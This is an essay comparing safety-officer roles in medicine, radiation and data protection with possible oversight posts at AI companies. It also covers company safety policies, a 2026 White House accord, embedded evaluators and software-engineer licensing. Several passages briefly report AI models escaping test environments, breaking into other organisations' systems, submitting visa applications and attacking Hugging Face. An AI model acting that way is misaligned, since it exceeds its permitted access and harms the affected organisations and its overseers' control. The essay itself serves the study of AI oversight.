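A radiation safety officer oversees radioactive material in places such as hospitals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires hospitals to give the officer enough authority, time and organisational freedom to stop unsafe operations. Management must also put the officer's authority in writing, and the hospital must keep signed records of the arrangement for as long as it holds its licence (NRC, 2024).

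The Arkansas Department of Health's *Delegation of Radiation Safety Officer Authority* is a one-page model letter for the chief executive to sign. It gives the officer power to shut down operations "where justified by radiation safety" and allows her to raise issues with the state regulator at any time. It also has a blank for the number of hours a week she will spend on the job. Copies go to the heads of the affected departments. If the officer orders a senior doctor to stop, she can show him the letter as proof of her authority.

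The European Union's Qualified Person has a narrower but stronger power. A manufacturer can't legally sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person certifies that it was made and checked according to the law and the terms of the medicine's approval. Every medicine manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with a relevant degree and at least two years' practical experience.

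The company could try another Qualified Person, but the second one would have to personally certify the same batch. If the company replaces a Qualified Person unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately. National authorities can discipline Qualified Persons who neglect their duties, and may suspend them while a case is under way. Qualified Persons therefore have some of the leverage that a licence gives an engineer.

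The data protection officer's role comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Public bodies must appoint one, and so must companies whose main business involves tracking people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as medical records. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it obeys the law and deals with the regulator.

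The GDPR protects the data protection officer's independence more explicitly than the rules for the other posts protect theirs. Nobody may instruct her on how to do the job, and the employer may not dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management and may not hold another role that conflicts with this one. But she can't block anything, and a company can launch a product over her objection even if she considers it illegal. The company, not the officer, must notify the regulator of a serious data breach, normally within 72 hours.

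| | Biosafety officer (US) | Responsible Official (US) | Radiation safety officer (US) | Qualified Person (EU) | Data protection officer (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Institution | Institution, with government approval | Management of the licensed organisation | Manufacturer, from people with the legal qualifications | Company or public body |
| Reports to | Biosafety committee and institution | Must have access to senior managers | Management | Not fixed by EU law | Highest level of management |
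| Power to stop work | None in the NIH Guidelines | Has authority to act for the institution | Yes | Can block a batch by refusing to certify it | None |
| Protection from dismissal | None in the NIH Guidelines | No special protection, but the institution must report her departure | Nuclear whistleblower law | No special protection, but the company must report an unexpected replacement | Employer can't dismiss her for doing the job |
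| Duty to tell a regulator | None; the institution, committee and lead researcher must | Yes, for certain events | Mostly the licence holder's duty; the Arkansas letter leaves her free to do so | Mostly the manufacturer's duty | None; the company must report breaches |
| Personal liability | None in the NIH Guidelines | Possible fines | Possible sanctions for deliberate misconduct | Possible suspension, and penalties under national law | None under the GDPR for the company's breaches |

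### How well do these officers perform?

There is little good evidence on whether safety officers prevent accidents. Most of it comes from investigations after something went wrong, which can show how a safety officer's role failed but not how often it worked.

A fatal fire at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) is one of the clearest examples. On 29 December 2008 Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, was handling a chemical that ignites on contact with air when it set her clothes alight. She wasn't wearing a lab coat, and she died 18 days later. A university safety inspector had visited the laboratory that October and recorded that people there weren't wearing lab coats. The laboratory hadn't fixed the problems he listed when the fire broke out.

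This was a chemical accident, but the inspector's position was much like a biosafety officer's. He found the danger two months before the accident, wrote it down and told the right people. California's workplace safety agency fined UCLA nearly $32,000. Prosecutors charged the university and the professor who ran the laboratory, though neither case ended in a conviction. Somebody needed to close the laboratory until its staff wore lab coats, since better inspection would not have helped Sangji much.

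In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber that researchers used to expose animals to the bacteria. Brucella was a select agent, so the university had a Responsible Official and a legal duty to report the infection immediately. It didn't tell the government until April 2007, after a watchdog group called the Sunshine Project had asked for its records. The government suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. The records request led to a report when the legal duty hadn't, which is a fairly strong argument for NIH's plan to publish incident reports. However, an institution that hides an accident from the government could also leave it off a website.

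In 2004 the Sunshine Project asked hundreds of biosafety committees for their minutes and reported that many rarely met or wouldn't supply the documents. The group was campaigning against research on biological weapons, so it was not a neutral source. Now that committees must publish their minutes, less partisan researchers could repeat the exercise. They could count how often committees reject projects or demand changes, and check whether those with a biosafety officer do so more often.

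Officers describe large differences between institutions. ABSA International attached anonymous comments from its surveys of biosafety professionals to its 2026 letter. One officer with ten years in academia wrote that where safety isn't a priority, there is minimal oversight and a lot of "checking the box", and complained that the executive who hands out grant money and recruits star scientists also oversees compliance. Another wanted the law to stop managers from overriding a safety officer and declaring their own facility safe. People with grievances are more likely to write such comments, so the comments can't show how common the problems are. But twelve respondents endorsed a call to give biosafety committees the same leverage as the committees that review research on humans and animals. Under federal rules, a committee that reviews human research can suspend a study already running.

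Stronger powers don't guarantee that anyone will use them. Between 2002 and 2008, doctors at a veterans' hospital in Philadelphia gave many prostate cancer patients the wrong dose of radiation by misplacing tiny radioactive seeds. The NRC counted 97 such errors and proposed a fine of $227,500. The New York Times reported in 2009 that the equipment for checking doses hadn't worked for over a year, and that the hospital's radiation safety committee had known and done nothing. The treatments continued, even though such committees normally include a radiation safety officer with authority to stop unsafe ones.

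Of these groups, only data protection officers have been surveyed on a large scale. In 2023 European privacy regulators collected more than 17,000 replies from officers and the organisations that employ them. Most replies were encouraging, and the typical officer had clear tasks and received no instructions on how to carry them out. But the regulators also found officers who had too few resources, held other roles that conflicted with this one, or couldn't report directly to top management. These results are probably too favourable, because officers answering a regulator's questionnaire have a reason not to incriminate their employers.

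In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries may protect data protection officers from dismissal more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as employers can still remove an officer who is unqualified or doesn't do the job. The case began when the German company Leistritz dismissed its officer in 2018, citing a reorganisation. German law allows dismissal only for a serious reason, and the company argued that this rule went further than the GDPR permitted. In another German case, the court ruled in 2023 that an officer has a conflict of interest if a second role lets him decide why and how the organisation uses personal data.

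Regulators have punished companies for such conflicts. In 2022 Berlin's data protection authority announced a €525,000 fine against part of a retail group. Its data protection officer was also managing director of two companies that handled data for it, so he was supposed to monitor decisions he had made himself.

### Does the post become paperwork?

Critics argue that an officer whom the institution appoints, pays and can replace will end up producing documents. One of ABSA's respondents compared the arrangement to leaving "the foxes to guard the hen house". The officer records that a risk assessment exists and that everyone has done the training, and the institution can point to her files after an accident. Even a conscientious officer will sensibly spend more of her time on records if managers ignore her objections but praise her for tidy files.

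The UCLA case fits this criticism well, and the stronger posts address it in several ways. The GDPR makes a data protection officer harder to punish, which gives the officer less to fear, but managers can still ignore the officer's advice. The radiation safety officer's letter gives her the power to act, which would have been useful at UCLA. But she has to be willing to interrupt the work of a colleague, perhaps a far more senior one, on evidence that may be uncertain, and the Philadelphia hospital case suggests that this is difficult.

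The Qualified Person is in a better position than the radiation safety officer because the medicine stays in the warehouse until she signs. If a radiation safety officer is unsure or intimidated and does nothing, the work carries on. Managers can still pressure the Qualified Person, but they have to persuade her to make a false statement in her own name, which is much harder than persuading someone to keep quiet. Of all the designs, this one probably does the most to prevent the post from becoming a formality.

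Requiring an officer to sign for every change would hold up a great deal of harmless work in a research laboratory, because researchers change their plans every week, while a factory makes the same tablet thousands of times. NIH's system is a compromise in which the committee approves a project at the start and the officer watches what happens afterwards. An institution could fairly easily fill the gap in that second stage by giving its biosafety officer a letter like the one from Arkansas, and by requiring the committee's approval before work she has stopped can resume.

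Certification also depends on knowing what to test for. In 2018 regulators across Europe recalled blood pressure tablets made with valsartan from a Chinese supplier because the valsartan contained an impurity that probably causes cancer. The impurity had probably been present since the supplier changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Qualified Persons had kept certifying batches over those years and had no reason to refuse, because the approved tests didn't cover the impurity.

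## Which of these duties could AI company safety staff carry?

Safety staff could take on a duty to record failed tests and report them to the board. This would require the employer's agreement but no new law. A duty to tell a regulator would suit outside auditors better, because the company has less control over their careers. By December 2026 the leading companies had created, or promised to create, most of the posts and committees that such duties would need, but nearly all of these arrangements are voluntary and few have deadlines.

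### The officer, the board and the internal auditor

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the AI company post most like the EU's Qualified Person for medicines. Under Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and receives reports from staff who think someone has broken it.

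On paper, this is more authority than American biosafety officers have. But the officer shares the final decision on a model's risks with the chief executive, and the policy neither specifies what happens if they disagree nor protects the officer from dismissal. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is hard to intimidate, but Kaplan presumably owns a large stake in the company and helps lead the research he has to judge. European law bars data protection officers from holding a second role that conflicts with the first.

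The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors, usually hear about a decision only after the chief executive and the officer have made it. But the board and the trust must both approve in advance if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, so Anthropic's adds little risk. An extra check is useful here because a company in a race can nearly always make this argument. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company can also use its risk reports to signal that the whole industry's risk is too high, even if it decides to proceed.

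Anthropic's staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't work under the officer. A board member must be among the people who can receive reports about the officer. In February 2026 Anthropic gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But an evaluator who loses an argument about how to interpret a test may have no breach to report.

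Anthropic also changes the policy often, and put five versions into effect between February and July 2026. In February, it dropped its commitment to reduce its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, arguing that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

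OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power to halt the release of a model, even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Delaware's attorney general set out this power in October 2025, when she agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, so the company would have trouble quietly removing the power. But the committee can only act on what it hears about, and OpenAI's compliance team decides which hotline reports to pass on.

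Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a way around that filter in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors at large companies check whether the systems for managing risk work. They are employees, but they are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, so at an AI company the head of research couldn't overrule or fire them. Schuett argues that they could find weak safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. He doesn't claim that this would be enough, but he thinks companies should adopt ordinary good practice before inventing something new.

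### The White House accord

Six companies have now promised something close to Schuett's design. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the commitment followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission.

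The text, most of which appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
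3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker, because the companies only "will aim to have" a committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

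There is no penalty for missing any of these dates. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center replied that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and the signatories accept that turning it into law may eventually make sense.

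Public promises with dates are still useful, because anyone can ask the six companies in January who their auditor is. It will be harder to tell whether the internal team has any independence, since the accord requires only that companies "empower" it, and a company could probably comply by renaming an existing team.

The accord copies the structure that public companies use for their accounts, with internal checks, an outside auditor and a board committee. It leaves out the deadlines and the compulsory report to a regulator that give section 10A, the American law on auditors, much of its force. It gives individual employees no duties or rights. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack, while executives pushed for faster testing. An internal team and a board committee might have helped, but only if someone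 had been obliged to bring them those concerns.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

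OpenAI followed in November with four groups that study or test AI models, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, which could matter a lot if the finding concerns a model about to be released.

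Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner's agency can order the bank to change its behaviour, while METR's main power is to publish. But an embedded assessor hears about problems much earlier than an auditor who visits once a year, and can directly question the people who ran a test.

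An overruled evaluator could also take her concerns to an assessor, as long as she is sure her employer allows it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn will have made some people doubt this. Companies could remove the doubt by naming the assessors in each employment contract as people to whom staff may speak freely.

The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to meet the December deadline with the assessors they already have. Illinois will require more from 2028, when SB 315, passed in July 2026, obliges large frontier developers to have independent audits every year. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. An annual audit is too slow to stop a particular release, but it could establish afterwards whether a company had followed its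 own procedures, if people wrote down what they did.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company's framework requires stronger filters for any model that correctly answers more than half of 200 questions about troubleshooting virus experiments. Ten days before a model's planned release, an evaluator runs the test, and the model gets 114 questions right, or 57%.

Her team lead objects that 40 of the questions closely resemble a paper the model probably saw in training. The model got 36 of those right. Without them, it scores 78 out of 160, or 49%, and he records a pass. He may be correct, but he removed the questions after seeing the result, and the stronger filters would delay the release by weeks.

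No company has announced a procedure quite like the one below, which combines parts from several professions.

The evaluator has to report to the safety officer whenever a test crosses a written limit and somebody decides that the result doesn't count. By the end of Monday she writes one page giving the score, the limit and what could go wrong if the model really is over it. The team lead must answer in writing by the end of Tuesday, and on Wednesday morning the evaluator sends both pages to the safety officer. This protects the team lead as well as her, because his reasons are on file if he turns out to be right.

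**The safety officer (Wednesday to Friday).** Once the officer receives the file, the release is on hold until the officer signs, much as a batch of medicine can't be released until a Qualified Person certifies it. The officer has until Friday evening to get somebody outside the team to repeat the test with new questions. The model answers 47 of 80 correctly, or 59%. The officer refuses to sign. The chief executive disagrees, pointing out that a model whose true score was exactly 50% would do at least this well about 7% of the time. The officer records both views and sends the file to the board committee and the outside auditor that night.

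**The board committee (the following Monday).** Only the committee can overrule the officer. It meets by Monday evening and hears from the evaluator without executives present. The minutes record how each director voted and why. In this case the directors side with the chief executive, because the evidence is uncertain and a rival is about to launch a similar model.

**The outside auditor (Tuesday).** The auditor has had the file since Friday and has to decide only whether the company followed its own framework. Deciding whether the model is safe would take far longer. The auditor signs an opinion that the company didn't follow the framework, because it doesn't let anyone drop questions after seeing the score.

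**The regulator (Wednesday or Thursday).** Under a timetable borrowed from section 10A, the company has one business day to notify the regulator and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy hasn't arrived by Wednesday evening, the auditor reports directly to the regulator on Thursday.

Even with these tight deadlines, the regulator might hear about the problem only hours before the model's release on Thursday. The hold would therefore have to continue for a fixed period after the notice, perhaps two weeks, to give the regulator time to object.

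| Rung | Deadline | Written record | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Report on Monday, send the file on by Wednesday | Her page and the team lead's reply | Voluntary |
| Safety officer | Friday | Second test and signed decision | Voluntary; Anthropic has such an officer but no fixed deadline |
| Board committee | Monday | Minutes with votes and reasons | Voluntary under the accord; OpenAI's commitment to Delaware covers its committee's power to halt a release |
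| Outside auditor | Tuesday | Signed opinion | Voluntary; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028 |
| Regulator | Wednesday from the company, or Thursday from the auditor | Dated notice | Voluntary for a failed test; California requires reports of critical safety incidents |

Reporting to the regulator is the weakest step today. California's rule on incidents generally doesn't cover a failed test before release, because it applies to things that have already gone wrong. State law forbids the company to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so publishing the 49% and hiding the 57% might be illegal. It also protects the evaluator if she reports certain dangers or violations, but doesn't require her to report them.

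The federal task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, has told companies that it won't tolerate "delayed notification". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. One of its leaders is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and other problems. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It could usefully decide whether companies should report failed tests.

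Companies could make the lower rungs of this procedure binding without waiting for federal action. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that wrote the procedure into its published framework could face a penalty for ignoring it. Anthropic keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separate from the documents it uses to comply with SB 53, so breaking a promise in the policy wouldn't necessarily break the law unless those documents contain the same promise.

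The best objection to the procedure is that it punishes companies for setting clear limits. A company that has to stop a release whenever a model scores above 50% may raise the limit to 70%, or replace it with a vague promise to consider the evidence. A regulator or an industry body could prevent this by setting the same limits for everyone, but they would have to agree on the limits.

### When is a model unsafe?

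Many real disputes won't involve a limit as clear as the one in the example. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has crossed one of its risk thresholds. It prefers to require a strong argument that the model is safe, and accepts that companies may differ widely on what a good argument is. Part 205 excuses a lawyer if a competent colleague could reasonably disagree. A similar threshold for AI safety staff would rarely be met, because competent AI researchers often disagree.

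Laboratory safety offers a partial answer, which is to have a biosafety committee approve a risky experiment and its conditions before the work begins. An AI company could likewise set the questions and the pass mark before anyone tests the model, and automatically escalate any later change. This is why the evaluator in the example has a strong case even though nobody knows whether the model is dangerous.

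Where a company can't set a numerical threshold, an unresolved written disagreement could start the process. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its employees file a formal differing opinion when they disagree with a decision. The panel that reviews the opinion includes someone from a list the employee proposed. A similar system would suit AI safety well, because employees wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a rule.

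Neither method shows whether the pass mark is set at the right level, or whether the company is testing for the right danger. Qualified Persons faced the same problem with the contaminated valsartan tablets, and the only answer the older fields have is to learn from accidents.

A check at release may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before anyone would have asked a safety officer to approve a release. Dangerous tests need someone who can interrupt them, like a hospital's radiation safety officer. Evaluators could hold that power, since they are already watching the model and stopping a test costs the company far less than delaying a product.

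### Shares and secrets

Nearly everyone on the ladder inside the company may own shares in it. The evaluator could lose her unvested shares if she is dismissed, and a delayed release might reduce the value of the shares she keeps. This is a particular concern at Anthropic, which by late September had issued a prospectus for a public share sale. Shareholders have some reason to be careful, because a disaster could ruin the company, but they would bear only a small part of the harm and would get much of the benefit of an early release.

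Auditors may not own shares in a company they audit. Anthropic already applies this rule to the outside reviewers of its risk reports and to everyone above them in their organisations. It could apply the rule to its safety officer too.

Companies could also pay evaluators in cash instead of shares. Replacing a $2 million share grant that vests over four years would cost $500,000 a year per person, or $25 million a year for a team of 50, which the largest developers could easily afford. Some good researchers would probably refuse the job if they thought the shares would be worth far more.

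A cheaper option is to vest all of an employee's shares at once if the company dismisses her within two years of a report, unless an independent arbitrator finds serious misconduct. This removes the threat of losing her shares, but she would still benefit from a successful launch.

Secrecy is a problem at every step. The virus questions in the example could help someone make a weapon, so the evaluator can't attach them to an email and the auditor can't publish them. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and a manager who wants to hide a result can claim it is too sensitive to share.

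Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens deal with part of this problem by having the government vet their Responsible Officials in advance. AI companies could do the same for the safety officer, at least two directors and the auditor, so that none of them has to wait for clearance during a ten-day dispute.

The best template for notifying the regulator is the "noisy withdrawal" that the SEC once proposed for lawyers, which would have alerted the SEC without revealing the client's secrets. The auditor's notice could likewise give only the model's name, the date and a statement that the company hadn't followed its framework. Officials with the right clearance could then read the rest at the company's offices.

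The public would see much less. Anthropic has promised to disclose every redaction in its published risk reports, usually with a short reason. In a full outside review, reviewers see almost everything and can comment publicly on whether the redactions were fair. Anthropic must have such a review only if it concludes that a model can automate AI research, or something close to it, and the public report leaves out important information. Otherwise, a review happens only if the trust asks for it or the company chooses to have one. None of the older professions has found a way to let the public check evidence that would be dangerous to publish.

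## What happened when software engineers were offered a licence?

Few software engineers took up the licence. Texas began licensing them in 1998 and a national exam followed in 2013, but only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and it ended in 2019. Uptake was low mainly because most people who write software work for the company that sells it, and American law generally lets them do so without a licence. Safety staff at AI companies are in much the same position.

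### Texas goes first

An American who wants to become a licensed Professional Engineer typically needs an accredited engineering degree, four years' experience, recommendations from licensed engineers and passes in two exams. The first covers the fundamentals of engineering and the second practice in a particular branch.

In June 1998 the Texas engineering board added software engineering to the branches it licensed. No software exam existed, so the board accepted experience. Black Marble's *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)* lists the requirements as nine references and 16 years of engineering experience, or 12 years with an accredited degree, or six with a doctorate. Texas closed this route in 2006, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). For the next seven years, a software engineer who wanted a Texas licence had to pass an exam in another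 branch of engineering.

### Why the ACM said no

Texas had asked two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design a software exam. The ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing, which it considered premature. In June 2000 the ACM left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee was becoming a vehicle for licensing. The ACM didn't oppose professional duties in general, since the two societies had just written their strict code of ethics for software engineers.

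The ACM's main worry was that a licence would give false assurance. When an ACM panel asked the Texas board why it wanted to license software engineers, the board's representatives said they wanted to assure public safety. The panel agreed that no licence could do that, because nobody knew how to test whether a person would write safe programs. *Not Now, Not Like This*, a column defending the ACM council's decision, says, "We do not have building codes for programs." Some panel members thought licensing was inevitable and wanted to help shape it, but the majority feared that the ACM's help would look like an endorsement.

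The ACM then set up a task force on safety-critical software, such as the software that runs aircraft and medical devices. The task force unanimously opposed licensing under the existing system, according to its chairs' paper, *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002). The field had no agreed body of knowledge on which to test applicants. An IEEE committee was trying to write one down, but had left out the special knowledge that safety-critical software requires.

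The exams were also a poor fit. The first one tested chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. All the questions had to be multiple choice because candidates had gone to court over answers that examiners marked subjectively. A typical exam took three years to update. Knight and Leveson feared malpractice suits too. Courts had refused to hear such claims against software engineers, partly because theirs wasn't a licensed profession. If software engineers were licensed, jurors and insurers might gradually decide what counted as good engineering.

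Dennis Frailey, a software engineer who favoured licensing, saw legal liability as an advantage. His *Licensing Software Engineers* (1999) argues that accepted standards let customers seek redress and competent engineers defend themselves. He also thought it was unreasonable to demand that a licence guarantee good work, because a medical licence doesn't rule out bad surgery but does make it less likely. He warned that if computing professionals refused to help write the rules, people with other motives would write them.

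In *Software Engineering*, the computer scientist David Parnas (2021) gives a good answer to the objection about knowledge. He accepts that any list of facts about software will soon be out of date, since much of it concerns particular tools. He would instead license people on their capabilities, meaning whether they can apply a small set of lasting principles to a real design. People judge surgeons this way, though it would be hard to test with multiple-choice questions.

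Frailey was right that a licence can be useful without guaranteeing anything, but it has to cover the people who build the dangerous systems. The Texas licence mostly didn't, because it was compulsory only for consultants and others who sold their services to the public, while companies' own employees wrote nearly all the safety-critical software.

Two professors at Rice University in Houston, who had been sceptical of licensing from the start, assessed it after four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*. Although they had renamed their software engineering course "software construction", they concluded that licensing had had "practically no effect, either positive or negative". No student had asked them about it, and their graduates at Texas software companies barely knew it existed.

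### The exam that 81 people took

Supporters hoped that a proper exam would change this. From 2007, NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board campaigned together for one. Ten state licensing boards wrote in support, according to C+S Engineer. NCEES, the boards' national organisation, first offered the exam in 2013. Laplante forecast in *Safe and secure software systems* that at least ten states would require licences for certain software engineers by 2013, and that the rest would probably follow within a few years.

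The exam averaged about 16 candidates a sitting. NSPE compared the number of people taking it for the first time in 2017 with those for other exams that NCEES held once a year:

| Exam | First-time candidates |
|---|---|
| Chemical | 317 |
| Architectural | 90 |
| Industrial and systems | 65 |
| Naval architecture and marine | 55 |
| Agricultural and biological | 37 |
| Software | 15 |

In February 2018, the NCEES board decided to end the software engineering exam after April 2019. NCEES reviews any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates from its member boards' territories in two consecutive sittings. According to NCEES, only 19 people registered for the April 2018 sitting. Tim Miller, its director of exam services, told NSPE that few software engineering graduates were taking even the first exam, and that it was hard to get people to take an exam if state boards weren't regulating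 the work.

NCEES had earlier dropped its aeronautical exam too. Aircraft design is at least as dangerous as most software, but governments control it mainly by certifying the aircraft. So a field can still be regulated after a licence fails, as long as somebody competent checks the product.

### The industrial exemption

The industrial exemption, which lets engineers work on their own employer's products without a licence, made the software licence unnecessary and is much older than the software industry. Every state had an engineering licence law by 1950. *NSPE Makes Progress in Campaign Against Exemptions* (Golden, 2017) repeats a common account that manufacturers resisted these laws, so legislators added the exemption to get them passed. Many states have since widened it.

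*The Texas Engineering Practice Act* exempts a company's employees from needing a licence to research, develop or design its products, and it explicitly counts computer software as a product (Texas Legislature). California's exemption may matter more for AI because most of the leading American developers are there. It expressly covers research and development corporations, along with their consultants and contract workers, but not civil engineering (California Legislature).

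Nobody seems to have a precise count of the engineers who work under these exemptions. *Unlicensed Engineers Working for Licensure Exemption Organizations*, a post on a civil engineers' forum, puts the share at up to 80%. The United States has very roughly 1.7 million engineers, not counting software developers, so up to about 1.4 million of them would be working under the exemptions. Software developers would add well over a million more. The post is by a critic of the exemptions, but the 80% figure is reasonably consistent with Knight and Leveson's 2001 finding that about 40% of civil engineers and 10% of electrical engineers had licences.

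The exemption also covers work on which many lives depend. NSPE's *South Carolina PEs Push Back Against Industrial Exemption Bill* reports that in 2013 the state extended it to engineers who design and build aircraft for federally certified manufacturers. NSPE wants to abolish such exemptions because exempt engineers have no legal duty to put safety first. The mechanical engineers' society, ASME, defends them in *Industrial Exemption* (2014), at least for companies with proper insurance and safeguards, arguing that these companies have their own reasons to make safe products. This is true of many manufacturers, but when a company's safeguards fail, an engineer it has overruled has no such legal duty to cite.

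Despite the exemption in Texas, the state's engineering board may require a licensed engineer to design and seal certain products that the public uses, if this is necessary for safety. In principle, the board could therefore require a seal on some kinds of software without a new licensing law.

### Who may call themselves an engineer?

Canadian regulators had an extra power because the law there protects the word "engineer". In 2023 every province and territory reserved the title "software engineer" for licensed people, according to *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023). But each regulated the work itself differently, and the regulators' national body admitted that this was troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development.

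Alberta's engineering regulator, APEGA, tried to stop unlicensed staff at two companies from using the title "engineer". The companies were Jobber, a software company in Edmonton, and iStock, which belongs to Getty Images. Technology companies had already complained to the government in a 2022 letter that the restrictions were "onerous" and unnecessary, and that they needed the title to compete for staff with companies abroad.

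In early November 2023 the provincial government introduced a bill to let anyone use the title "software engineer". On 9 November a judge refused APEGA's request for an injunction, holding that technology workers who used the title weren't practising engineering (Mondaq's *Software Engineer an Industry Norm or a Professional Designation*). The new law took effect on 7 December. APEGA appealed the ruling the next day because it feared the decision would weaken its control of the word "engineer" in other fields. In 2024 the Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot (Mondaq's *Eye on Regulation*).

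Anyone in Alberta who practises engineering still needs a licence, whatever their job title. A government spokesperson said the ruling supported its view that the title had no effect on public safety (Global News' *Engineers Canada urges Alberta to reconsider change to rules around engineer title*). APEGA replies in *Regulating Licensed Software Engineers to Protect Public Safety* that the change makes the software industry harder to regulate. The government has the better argument about safety, since a programmer who changes her job title to "developer" writes the same code. But the title had given APEGA an easy way to spot people who might be practising without a licence, and it will now have to look at the work they do.

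In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech limits how far a state can restrict who calls themselves an engineer. After a camera caught his wife running a red light, Mats Järlström, an Oregon man with a Swedish degree in electrical engineering, worked out that the standard formula for yellow lights didn't allow for drivers who slow down to turn. When he sent his findings to the state engineering board and the media, calling himself an engineer, the board fined him $500 for practising engineering without a licence.

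Jarlstrom sued, and the board conceded that it had violated his rights. In *Jarlstrom v. Aldridge et al* (2018), Magistrate Judge Beckerman went further and struck the word "engineer" from the state's title law. She found that the word has no fixed meaning, unlike "M.D.", and that many people with no professional training have it in their job titles. The state can still reserve the title "professional engineer".

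The judge left Oregon's restrictions on engineering practice in place. She found that the board had been wrong to apply them to Järlström, because he was working on his own behalf. But the board had also pursued people who wrote technical reports for clients, including one for a group opposing a dump, and she thought those cases were probably legitimate. If a state licensed AI evaluation in the same way, an unlicensed researcher could publish her own criticism of a model, but might break the law if a campaign group hired her to write it.

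### Why so few wanted the licence, and whether AI would differ

The lack of a legal need was probably the biggest cause. Parnas thinks progress on licensing software developers hardly matters without laws that reserve certain work for licensed people, which he calls "demand-side legislation". But this can't be the only cause, because many chemical engineers also work for exempt manufacturers, yet the chemical exam had 21 times as many first-time takers as the software exam in 2017. Chemical engineering students learn much of what the first exam tests, while a computer science graduate would have to study thermodynamics for it. Both problems would apply to AI safety staff, who come from an even wider range of fields.

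Employers didn't ask for the licence either. Software companies can judge competence for themselves, as the Rice professors pointed out, and so can AI companies when they hire researchers. But the public relies on outside auditors of AI companies and can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one. There might therefore be demand for a licence for auditors, though not for researchers.

Fast-changing knowledge explains less of the low uptake than the ACM's arguments might suggest. NCEES wrote an exam, and there is little sign that people avoided it because it was out of date. Fast-changing knowledge can still make a licence less useful, and the problem is worse in AI. An exam written at the end of 2023 and updated three years later would have missed most of the development of the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare. Parnas's approach would help a little. For example, an examiner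 could give candidates an unfamiliar model and a flawed safety test, and ask them to find the flaw.

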